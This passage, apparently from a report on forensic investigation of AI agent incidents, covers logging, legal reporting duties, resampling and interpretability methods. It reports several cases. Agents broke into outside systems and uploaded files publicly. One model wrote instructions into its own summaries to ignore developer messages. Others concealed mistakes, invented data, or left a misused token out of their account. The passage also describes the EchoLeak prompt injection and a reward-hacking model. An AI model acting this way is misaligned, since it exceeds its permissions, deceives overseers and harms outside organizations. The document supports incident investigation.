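None of these records identifies the cause by itself. Testing a suspected cause, such as the note, requires a rerun, and many of the records matter mainly because a rerun is impossible without them. Reasoning traces belong in the log too, within the limits described in the previous section.

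If an agent reads an out-of-date note and an employee corrects it the next morning, a log entry with only the file name will lead investigators to the corrected text. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026) recommend recording the version of any outside material an agent uses, or its full content if it has no version number or the agent can edit it.

A model's name may not identify the exact version, since a provider may update a model without telling its customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call for "model version attestation", a timestamped and verifiable link between a behaviour and the exact model version, configuration and retrieved material that produced it. Without one, an outside investigator usually has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

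The basic settings to record for a run's randomness are the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, and the seed, which starts the random number generator. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, argues that a log should also let investigators recover the random draws themselves. In one constructed example, a search result affects a decision directly and also through a later tool call, with equal weight. The tool call normally follows the search result, but one time in ten it does the opposite. On those runs the two effects cancel out, so replaying the run with a different search result and the same random draws gives the same decision. Changing an irrelevant step would also leave the decision the same, so investigators need the record of the draws to tell the two cases apart. Nobody knows how often this happens in real agents. Even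 a recorded seed may not reproduce a run exactly, because the way a server groups requests can change the results slightly.

A compaction summary can help cause an incident as well as record it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had written instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. The company found 27 such summaries (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An investigator would need the summary to see these instructions and the original transcript to tell where they came from.

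A company's own messages are the best protection against the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. An engineer who now thinks the risk was obvious can check whether anyone mentioned it beforehand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to preserve this organizational context, including approvals, assumptions about risk, and design changes made after release, along with the technical logs. But a company usually chooses which messages outsiders see, as OpenAI did with its testers' remarks about GPT-4o.

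### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems and rank nine kinds of evidence, from the most volatile to the most stable:

1. Activations and other working memory on the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The context window, meaning the exact text the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved documents.
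3. Requests and tool calls on their way across the network.
4. The memory of the server program that runs the agent.
5. Logs of requests and responses, if somebody switched logging on.
6. The collection of documents the agent searches, which changes as people add and remove material.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory.
8. The weights.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer trained the model.

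Investigators should start with the most volatile evidence they can reach, even if more stable evidence would be more informative. Usually they can recover the first three kinds of evidence only if logging or monitoring was already running.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovering chip memory as largely aspirational with current tools. For a language model, losing this memory may matter less than its rank suggests, since a developer who has kept the weights and the text can usually recompute the activations. But if nobody saved the context window, investigators have to piece it together from the system prompt, the documents and the user's messages, and they may get the order wrong or include something that compaction had removed.

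The victim of an incident seldom has the stable evidence. A company whose agent deletes its files may have logs, but the developer usually keeps the weights and the training data, which could best explain the cause.

### One incident, three conclusions

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the training records. Grey-box access includes the logs, prompts, documents and tool records of a system in use, but not the model inside it. Black-box access includes only inputs, outputs and response times. In practice, access at a given level is often incomplete. An investigator might have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

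The two researchers follow an invented incident through all three levels. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant can search a collection of documents and carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. Somebody may have planted bad examples in the data used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job), corrupted a document, or hidden instructions in text the assistant read. The cause could also be a model update or a weak authorization system.

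The firm has grey-box access. It freezes the document collection, exports its logs and compares them. A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and the policy checks ran as configured. These results count against two explanations, but the firm can't examine the model, so it has medium confidence in its conclusion.

The developer has the fine-tuning data and traces the steering to poisoned examples in it, a finding the researchers rate as high-confidence. The regulator starts with transcripts and reported version names, then learns that the developer has already updated the model. The regulator can show that the harmful advice was systematic by studying a substitute model built to imitate the original. But it can't tell whether the cause was in the model or in its inputs, so its conclusion has low confidence.

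These conclusions are compatible, but they differ because some parties could rule out more explanations than others. A reader who saw only the regulator's report might think the cause was unknowable, even though the developer had the evidence all along.

However, the confidence ratings follow access a little too closely. Methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate and hard for anyone else to reproduce, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators, not proof. OpenAI had full access to GPT-4o, yet it still hedged with "may have" in its second account of the model's sycophancy. The developer in the example also has an interest in the answer. The firm could test a claim that a document in its own collection was to blame, but neither the firm nor the regulator could check a claim that the developer's training data was clean. The researchers describe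 their procedure as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

### What researchers ask developers to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that could be used to test them. It distinguishes system factors, such as training and the system prompt, from contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available. It also includes "cognitive errors", in which an agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice incorrectly. The term describes visible behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

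EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public notices describe what happened but not why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognized them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. Outsiders would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the history of Copilot's defences to investigate which happened. The answer affects the repair, since clearer labelling of outside text might help in the first case but do little in the second.

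Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask. The report should give the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature and seed, basic facts about the tools, and the logs in redacted form. Behind it, the company should by default store:

- complete inputs and outputs for every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first
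- times, session identifiers and component identifiers that link those records together
- a change log for each model version, covering training data, feedback, training methods and the surrounding software
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, and how the agent gained access to it.

The last item would have captured the step that the PocketOS agent's confession left out, its use of a token from an unrelated file.

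The records that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep include a description, for each tool request, of what the agent was probably trying to achieve. Somebody has to infer this, perhaps after the damage, so it is not really a record. The inference can be wrong for all the reasons that incident accounts are unreliable. The description should at least be labelled with its date and author, so that nobody later mistakes it for part of the log.

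Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to extend such lists to attacks on agents. An attack may develop over many steps, so they want a record of the whole path, including everything the agent read from or wrote to its long-term memory. They also ask for a record of the chain of delegation. When a person instructs one agent, which instructs a second, which calls a tool, the log should show who started the process and whose permissions each call used. In systems with several agents, the log should include the messages between them, because the system can fail even when each component works as intended.

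Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the autonomy an agent had by design from the autonomy it exercised. If an agent writes code that exposes private data and a person clicks "approve" before it runs, the incident differs from one in which the agent published the code unsupervised, even if both agents had the same permissions. They want the agent's full context stored in tamper-resistant form because a compromised agent might alter its own logs (covered in a later section).

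### Privacy, cost and contracts that forbid storage

These lists are expensive to follow and would put a lot of private material in one place. Agents read emails, browse websites and handle customer records, so a complete log of an agent's work contains much of what its users do. European data protection law requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied in depth how to balance privacy against the value of the evidence.

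Logs can also create security risks. The list from Pustozerova and colleagues includes the authentication tokens an agent used. After what happened at PocketOS, a log full of working tokens looks like a hazard, and investigators would usually need only an identifier for each token. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information in its report.

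They propose deciding separately what to log and what to disclose. A company can store detailed evidence under tight control and publish much less. For public reports they favour broad categories over narrative text, because a narrative can identify people. This protects privacy, but a ticked box labelled "misunderstood the instruction" is still a causal claim, and it gives readers even less to check the claim against than a paragraph would. Somebody outside the company therefore still needs confidential access to the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure programmes that let investigators work with the model on the developer's premises.

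To limit cost, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a short default period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. In 2025, Anthropic similarly stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

This works only if somebody notices the incident before the logs are deleted. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which models had uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, including one in October 2025. OpenAI said it had observed all the behaviour in the disclosure within the previous six months, so it apparently learned of the October upload more than four months after it happened. By then, a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted. Automatic alarms don't fully solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services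 in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Ezell and colleagues sensibly suggest keeping logs longer where mistakes would do more harm, such as when an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts.

Records are hardest to secure under zero-retention contracts, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved customers. Under these contracts, the developer does not store the customer's data unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and hope that strict eligibility rules will at least reduce misuse. The customer can still keep a copy of everything its software sent and received. But if the developer returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, that copy will not include the raw trace, which may not be stored anywhere.

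### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its most detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess whether people are creditworthy. In the United States, reporting duties come mostly from the states.

| Duty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| EU: log events automatically, keep logs for six months and give authorities access to them (high-risk systems) | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
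| EU: report and investigate serious incidents without first altering the system (high-risk systems) | Since August 2026, but perhaps not for systems already on the market |
| EU: explain decisions to the people they affect (high-risk systems) | Since August 2026, with the same doubt |
| EU: report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes |
| California: report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
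| New York and Illinois: report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No; from the beginning of 2027 |

The logging duties in the first row were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

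The postponement did not change Article 73 of the Act. Article 73(6) requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident after reporting it. Until it has informed the authorities, the company may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect later study of the causes. Mahale points out that, for sixteen months, the law requires companies to investigate causes but not to have kept the logs they would need. The right to an explanation has the same gap. A person refused credit can ask the lender what role the AI system played, but nobody is required to have recorded how the system reached its output.

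The ban on altering a system is the closest the Act comes to protecting the scene of an accident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the ban a crucial point in the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on Article 73. The draft also gives organizations that use a system 24 hours to tell its supplier about a serious incident, but that duty is in the postponed part of the Act.

Article 73(6) restricts changes to the system only until the authorities know about the incident, and the article does not require the company to keep a copy of the old version. A company also has good reason to change a harmful system quickly, as xAI did when it removed a line from Grok's prompt on the day of the antisemitic posts. Saving a copy of the prompt, settings and software first would let the company repair the system quickly without destroying the evidence.

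It is also unclear whom Article 73 currently binds. Mahale treats it as applying since August 2026, as do Pustozerova and colleagues. But the July regulation also rewrote Article 111(2), which now exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless they significantly change the design after that date. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act except its outright prohibitions, and every high-risk system now on the market would qualify. The regulation's preamble describes it as a grace period for systems whose design stays the same. A company could therefore argue that it has no duty to investigate yet. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

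The logging rules will leave gaps even after 2027. Except for remote biometric identification, the Act sets no minimum content for logs. Mahale found that the Commission, in its request for technical standards, only told the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12, which leaves the content open. A draft standard on logging, out for consultation until August 2026, may fill this gap. Companies will have to keep the technical description of a system for ten years but the logs of what it did for only six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an attacker who gradually poisons an agent's memory might not be discovered until after those six months.

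Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the detailed requirements, which come from a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause.

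This is the clearest case of companies having to explain an incident without also having to supply the evidence. When Ezell and colleagues examined a late draft of the code, the EU had not explained how to carry out a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. Under the draft, companies had to describe the chain of events only as far as they could reconstruct it, so a company with poor logs could submit a poor account and still comply. The scheduled updates do at least give companies regular chances to correct an early explanation.

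If a company supplies an AI system and also makes the underlying model, the AI Office can now order it to keep all the data the office considers necessary for checking compliance, and fine it if it refuses. The order can't recover logs the company has already deleted. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI reported the incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that OpenAI may not have been obliged to report the incident, because the Act defines serious incidents mainly by harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property.

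California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It includes loss of control of a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. One category requires no injury. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition, and the Illinois law is essentially the same. The Institute for Law & AI considers it far from clear whether the Hugging Face break-in triggered any of the three laws. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard.

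Under the deception category, the duty to report depends on the explanation for the model's behaviour. A false message from a model to its developer about what the model did may be reportable if the model was deceiving the developer, but not if it was mistaken. The developer makes that judgement first, from records that only it may have, and doesn't have to report the incident to the state if it decides the model was mistaken. If that explanation is wrong, the lack of a report could keep anyone who might correct the error from learning of the incident.

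### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It was under pressure because it had recently confirmed its part in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki, and Reuters had reported that its leaders knew for weeks without saying anything. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the incident did not fit neatly into either category in the EU's code, security breaches or serious harm. A voluntary rule can cover such cases, and OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure whether an incident is significant.

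Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. The company promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving other organizations, take longer. Security or legal obligations can delay the details on any track. Employees who think their colleagues were wrong to withhold an incident can appeal to senior leadership.

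OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, so the short deadlines apply only to cases it considers simple. The deadlines also govern only when an account appears, not whether outsiders can check it. Fried and Sabin, reporting on the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day, write that models set out to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. "Set out to" attributes a purpose to the models, which readers can't assess without the traces and commands behind the claim.

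Reporting quickly can also make an account less accurate. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. The new framework allows an initial notice while an investigation continues. Such a notice can safely describe what the logs already show, such as which system the agent entered and when. If it also offers a reason, it should identify the tests that nobody has run yet.

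## Testing a cause by rerunning the model and measuring its internals

The log of the invoice incident records only one run, so it can't show what the agent would have done without the out-of-date note. Investigators can study this by resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript.

To test whether the note caused the deletions, they restore the agent's full context from just before it opened the note, including the system prompt, the conversation, and the earlier commands and their results. They then rerun the agent from that point many times with the note unchanged and many times with it removed, keeping everything else the same, and count the deletions in each set. A single run of each kind would prove little because the agent's choices are partly random.

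The unedited reruns are as important as the edited ones because they show how often the agent deletes the invoices with the note in place. If the agent left the invoices alone in 97 of 100 runs without the note, the note would seem to have caused the deletion. But if it also left them alone in 97 of 100 runs with the note, the deletion was a rare event that the note did not make more likely.

### From a tendency to a single event

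Suppose the agent deletes the invoices in 30 of 100 reruns with the note and in 3 of 100 without it. The note raises the deletion rate by 27 percentage points. This tendency helps the company decide whether to clear out old notes, but the company also wants to know whether the note caused the actual deletion.

The agent spared the invoices in 70 of the 100 runs with the note, so the note does not guarantee a deletion. It may still have been necessary for one. Imagine that each run has its own sequence of random draws, and that investigators could play every sequence twice, with the note and without it. Out of 100 sequences, 30 end in deletion with the note. Only 3 end in deletion without it, so at most 3 of those 30 would have gone wrong anyway, and at least 27 needed the note:

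minimum chance that the note was necessary = (0.30 − 0.03) ÷ 0.30 = 0.90

Suppose the agent deletes the invoices in 20 of 100 runs without the note. Up to 20 of the 30 deletions might then have happened anyway, so the minimum falls to (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 0.30, or 0.33. The maximum is still 1, because the two sets of deletions might not overlap at all. The note might have misled the agent in some runs and made it more careful in others, causing all 30 deletions and preventing 20 different ones. It might equally have caused ten deletions and prevented none, which would produce the same deletion rates.

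The calculation assumes that the note was in effect randomly assigned, so that nothing else that affects deletion varied with it. Investigators can ensure this in their reruns by changing only the note. They also have to assume that the original run was comparable to the reruns. If the original session included a tool error that the reruns lack, the result may not apply to that session.

A hundred runs is also a small sample. The gap between 30 and 20 deletions has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the note might have no effect. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 570 runs of each kind. The figure of 0.90 is uncertain too, since 3 deletions in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of 8 per cent, which would lower the minimum to about 0.73.

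In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a research model was attacking outside computers during a security exercise when it recognized the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten further actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It never stopped when the company's name or other details were clearly fake. The model therefore had only a weak tendency to stop, but by the formula above, the signs of a real company were probably necessary when it did. Someone who had read only the original transcript might have thought the model would reliably stop when it recognized a real company.

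Even a weak tendency to stop can add up over a long run. If every stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would stop within the first twenty stretches about two times in three. If carrying on once makes a model more likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Which step made the difference

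An agent's session can have hundreds of steps, and investigators may not know which one to change. Mahale compares several measures of a step's effect, using the constructed example from the previous section. In that example, a search result affects the outcome both directly and through a tool call that reverses it one time in ten. The agent also makes two coin flips that affect nothing, one before the search and one after it, for a total of four steps. The search returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is the average of the search result and the tool call's result. In the run under investigation, both results were 1, so the outcome was 1.

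All the measures begin by redrawing one step, which means letting the agent choose again at that point. They differ in how they treat the later steps:

- The marginal total effect lets the later steps run again with fresh randomness.
- The total effect with common random numbers lets them run again, but with the random draws from the original run.
- The direct effect keeps the later actions exactly as they were.
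- The mediated effect is the total effect with common random numbers minus the direct effect, which leaves the part that works by changing later steps.

Each figure below is the average change from the original outcome of 1.

| Redrawn step | Marginal total effect | Total effect, common random numbers | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin flip | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
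| Search | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second coin flip | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The marginal measure gives the useless first coin flip the same score as the search. Rerunning the agent from the first step also redraws the search, which now returns 0 half the time, and the measure attributes the drop to the coin flip. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal in every run of this agent, so more reruns would not reveal a difference. An investigator makes the same mistake by rerunning an agent from some step, getting a different ending and blaming that step. Comparing two sets of fresh reruns, as in the test of the note, avoids this mistake because the later steps are redrawn in both.

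Common random numbers also remove the false effect, but they can hide a real one. When the search's two influences cancel out, as in the previous section, its total effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect on those runs is about 0.25 in size. Measuring the direct effect also has a weakness, because it forces the agent to repeat later actions that may no longer make sense. In the run in the table, if the redrawn search returned 0, the agent would make the same tool call only one time in ten.

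A measured effect of zero can also mean that the test changed nothing. If the agent always responds to the note with the same sentence, redrawing that sentence produces it again, so its measured effect is zero even if the sentence matters a lot. Investigators would have to edit the sentence instead. Mahale recommends reporting how often a redraw changed the step, along with the size of the measured effect.

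People may also mean different things by "the step that caused it". A rule from earlier work by Shah picks the last step that still makes a measurable difference, which is roughly where the outcome became settled. In 60 simulated runs of the four-step agent, this rule always picked the tool call, but the search had the largest total effect with common random numbers in 52 of them. In the invoice case, one method might pick the delete command and the other the reading of the note. Both answers are defensible, but a report has to state which meaning of "cause" it uses.

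Dividing an effect into percentages can give meaningless results when the direct and mediated effects oppose each other. A document might directly support a loan application but also prompt a later check that counts against it. In Mahale's example, the direct effect is −0.10 and the total effect is +0.30, so the mediated effect is +0.40, or 133 per cent of the total.

### Pairing the random choices

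Reusing random draws is difficult when two runs have different input text. A common way to pick a token is to lay the candidates along a line from 0 to 1, give each a segment as long as its probability, and take the one where a random number lands. Removing the note changes the probabilities. If a token near the start of the line gets a slightly longer segment, every boundary after it moves, and the same random number may land on a different token.

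Mahale used artificial probabilities to compare two ways of pairing the random token choices in two runs. In one comparison, 18 per cent of the probability had to move to turn one run's distribution into the other's. Maximal coupling, the best possible pairing method, picked the same token in both runs 82 per cent of the time. Sharing a random number between the runs did so between 63 per cent and 0.4 per cent of the time, with the lowest figure for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, close to the size that real models use. Maximal coupling requires both runs' probabilities, which takes extra computation. Mahale has not tested either method on a language model.

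Two methods of pairing runs can produce identical deletion rates with and without the note but give different answers about whether a particular run would have ended in deletion anyway. A finding that "the same run" did not delete the invoices once the note was removed therefore depends partly on how the investigators defined "the same run". The range of 0.33 to 1 in the example above is wide, but it holds for every method of pairing.

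### What can spoil a replay

Turning the randomness off does not guarantee identical runs. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token. The server groups requests differently depending on how busy it is, and the grouping slightly changes how the model's calculations are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which token the model picks. Software designed to give the same results for any grouping made all 1,000 answers identical, but a different chip or software version can still change them.

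Such differences invalidate a claim about one run with the same random draws, which depends on an exact copy, but not a comparison of rates, which only requires reruns that are typical of the model. To guard against them, Mahale replays the unedited transcript, measures how often the replay departs from the original, and disregards any effect smaller than that.

Sometimes even the rate of a behavior depends on how a developer runs the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and on numerical details of the computation, and it apparently did not occur when the researchers used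 the public version of the model. An outside investigator who tried to reproduce it might have concluded that the researchers had made a mistake.

Rerunning an agent with working tools could delete real invoices again, and a website the agent visited may have changed since. Mahale wants developers to label each tool by whether it is safe to repeat. Without a saved copy of what the agent read, investigators have to imitate the tools. In its longer reruns, Anthropic had a Claude model write the tools' responses. Anthropic acknowledges that these responses and its edits to the transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, so the model being rerun may behave unusually.

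The reruns begin partway through, so the transcript already contains whatever the model did earlier, and the model may continue a harmful plan simply because it has started one. Such a rerun tests the last part of the incident but doesn't show how the model got there. Anthropic also used other models to judge whether each rerun was harmful. It is more confident in the differences between sets of reruns than in the absolute rates, because a judge that is too strict with one set will usually be too strict with the other.

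A developer may also have withdrawn the model or updated it without notice. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, a company that only rents access can then replay just the parts it controls, such as documents and tools. Running a newer model on the old transcript shows only how the newer model would continue a session that another model began.

### Keeping the means to recompute activations

Resampling can show what changes an agent's behaviour, but not what the model represented internally when it acted. An interpretability snapshot would preserve some of that information by saving activations from important moments, such as just before the delete command, along with any measurements researchers had taken from them.

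Saving all of a model's activations would take a lot of storage. Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, has 5,120 main activations in each of its 64 layers, or about 330,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, these activations would take up about 65 gigabytes for a 100,000-token session, while the session's text would take up less than one megabyte.

A developer that has kept the weights and the exact text mostly doesn't need stored activations, because it can recompute them. This requires no random sampling, since the model processes the old transcript instead of generating it again. The text must include the hidden reasoning and show where compaction replaced earlier material. The developer should also record the software and numerical precision it used, since both affect rounding.

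Recomputing activations also lets investigators decide later which layers to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Measurements from just before the middle layer contained references to those flaws, while those from two-thirds of the way through contained references only to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Investigators who had saved only the later layer's activations would have missed why the model had those habits. Storing a few activations would still help investigators check that they had recomputed the rest from the right model and text.

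### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces a written description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for writing text that helps the reconstructor succeed. The researchers measure success as the

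fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that reconstructing from the text was no more accurate than always guessing the average activation. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers got readable text by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary passages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. When an NLA description attributes a thought to a model, some of the phrasing may come from Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what models think.

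NLAs can still help distinguish between explanations that fit the same transcript. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deliberate concealment. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how parts of the network influence an answer, also indicated that the model's own calculation outweighed the tool's result.

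The researchers looked for that second source of evidence because NLA descriptions contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that was not in the passage. Descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Investigators can check a claim about a text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspected something, and the researchers' error rates do not cover such claims.

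The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the original model never worked out. Even an accurate description can be easy to misread. For example, Anthropic found descriptions of a model building a justification for continuing, but notes that the model was writing an argument at the time, so the descriptions may only summarize the text.

As the scrambled-label control showed, information can be present in a model's activations without good evidence that the model's explanation used it. NLAs offer one way to test whether a model uses such information. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA description to replace the rabbit and related words with a mouse. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference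 to the model's own activations. When they added enough of the difference, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but it shows that the description had picked up something that affected the next line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see an advantage in using an NLA to read a model's activations rather than questioning the model afterwards. A model questioned later can reread the whole transcript and draw conclusions it had not drawn when it acted. The NLA's verbalizer receives a single activation from the time of the act, so it has less material for hindsight. However, an NLA can miss what the model has openly written. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that a blackmail scenario was staged, the NLA detected the suspicion less often than the model stated it, apparently because the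 researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

Sampling is hard to avoid because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The researchers consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents' sessions are often much longer. An investigator therefore has to choose which passages to examine, and one who already favours an explanation may choose passages likely to support it.

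### Scoring activations against a list of words

The template lens scores an activation against each word on a fixed list. To make the template for "blackmail", researchers collect short passages that lead naturally to that word and stop just before it, without using it earlier. They run the model on the passages and average its activations at the end of each. Then they subtract the average for all the words on the list and adjust for how activations usually vary. A high score for "blackmail" means that the activation resembles those recorded when the model was about to write that word.

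This is simpler than an NLA and leaves less room for invention, but a score for a single word is hard to interpret. A high score for "perhaps" might mean that the model is unsure of its conclusion, or that people usually hedge on the topic. Investigators need to compare the score with scores from similar text where they have no reason to expect doubt.

A developer known as ec75hash built two versions of the lens for Qwen3.6-27B and published the results, including the failures, in *Template lens* (2026). One version chose among 12 words and picked the right one 98 per cent of the time at the last layer. The other chose among 175 words, many of them close in meaning, and was right 31 per cent of the time at a layer near the end, compared with less than 1 per cent by chance. It matched 65 per cent of the passages to the right group of words, such as deception or honesty, compared with about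 25 per cent by chance.

The lens worked badly for some of the words that would be most useful in an investigation. "Scheming" and "duplicity" were among 13 words with weak templates, and the template for "bluff" also responded to cliffs. The lens found nothing when ec75hash looked only at the last few tokens before an answer, but it did pick up unspoken concepts at the words that had suggested them. Its biggest limitation is that it can't yet distinguish a model that is being deceptive from one that is discussing deception. NLAs can also fail to separate what a model is discussing from what it believes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model thought it was being tested, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

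Outside experts have had little chance to judge these tools. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, assesses the Jacobian lens, which the template lens extends to longer words. The reviewer expects it to be useful but limited in investigations, for example for suggesting hypotheses about strange behaviour. Resampling can then test these hypotheses. If activations from just before the delete command suggest that the invoice agent was relying on the note, the company can remove the note, rerun the agent repeatedly and count the deletions.

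Anthropic used both interpretability tools on its 2026 incidents and treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because both tools measure the same activations and researchers using either one can mistake a topic for a belief. Anthropic still puts the most trust in reasoning traces and the model's answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It regards resampling and interpretability as more sensitive to technical choices, although neither depends on the model reporting its reasons honestly. Experience helps researchers recognize the known faults of self-reports, but it cannot reveal a cause that the model never mentions.

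## Anthropic's two explanations of the same incidents

In 2026, a misconfigured test environment that should have had no internet connection let Claude models reach real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models broke into outside organizations' systems, took data and passwords, and in one case deleted a user's account.

Anthropic gave two explanations of these incidents within six weeks. Both include the misconfiguration, but they differ on why the models continued once they were outside the exercise environment. In each exercise, a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's systems. The prompt told the model it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look.

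### The July explanation

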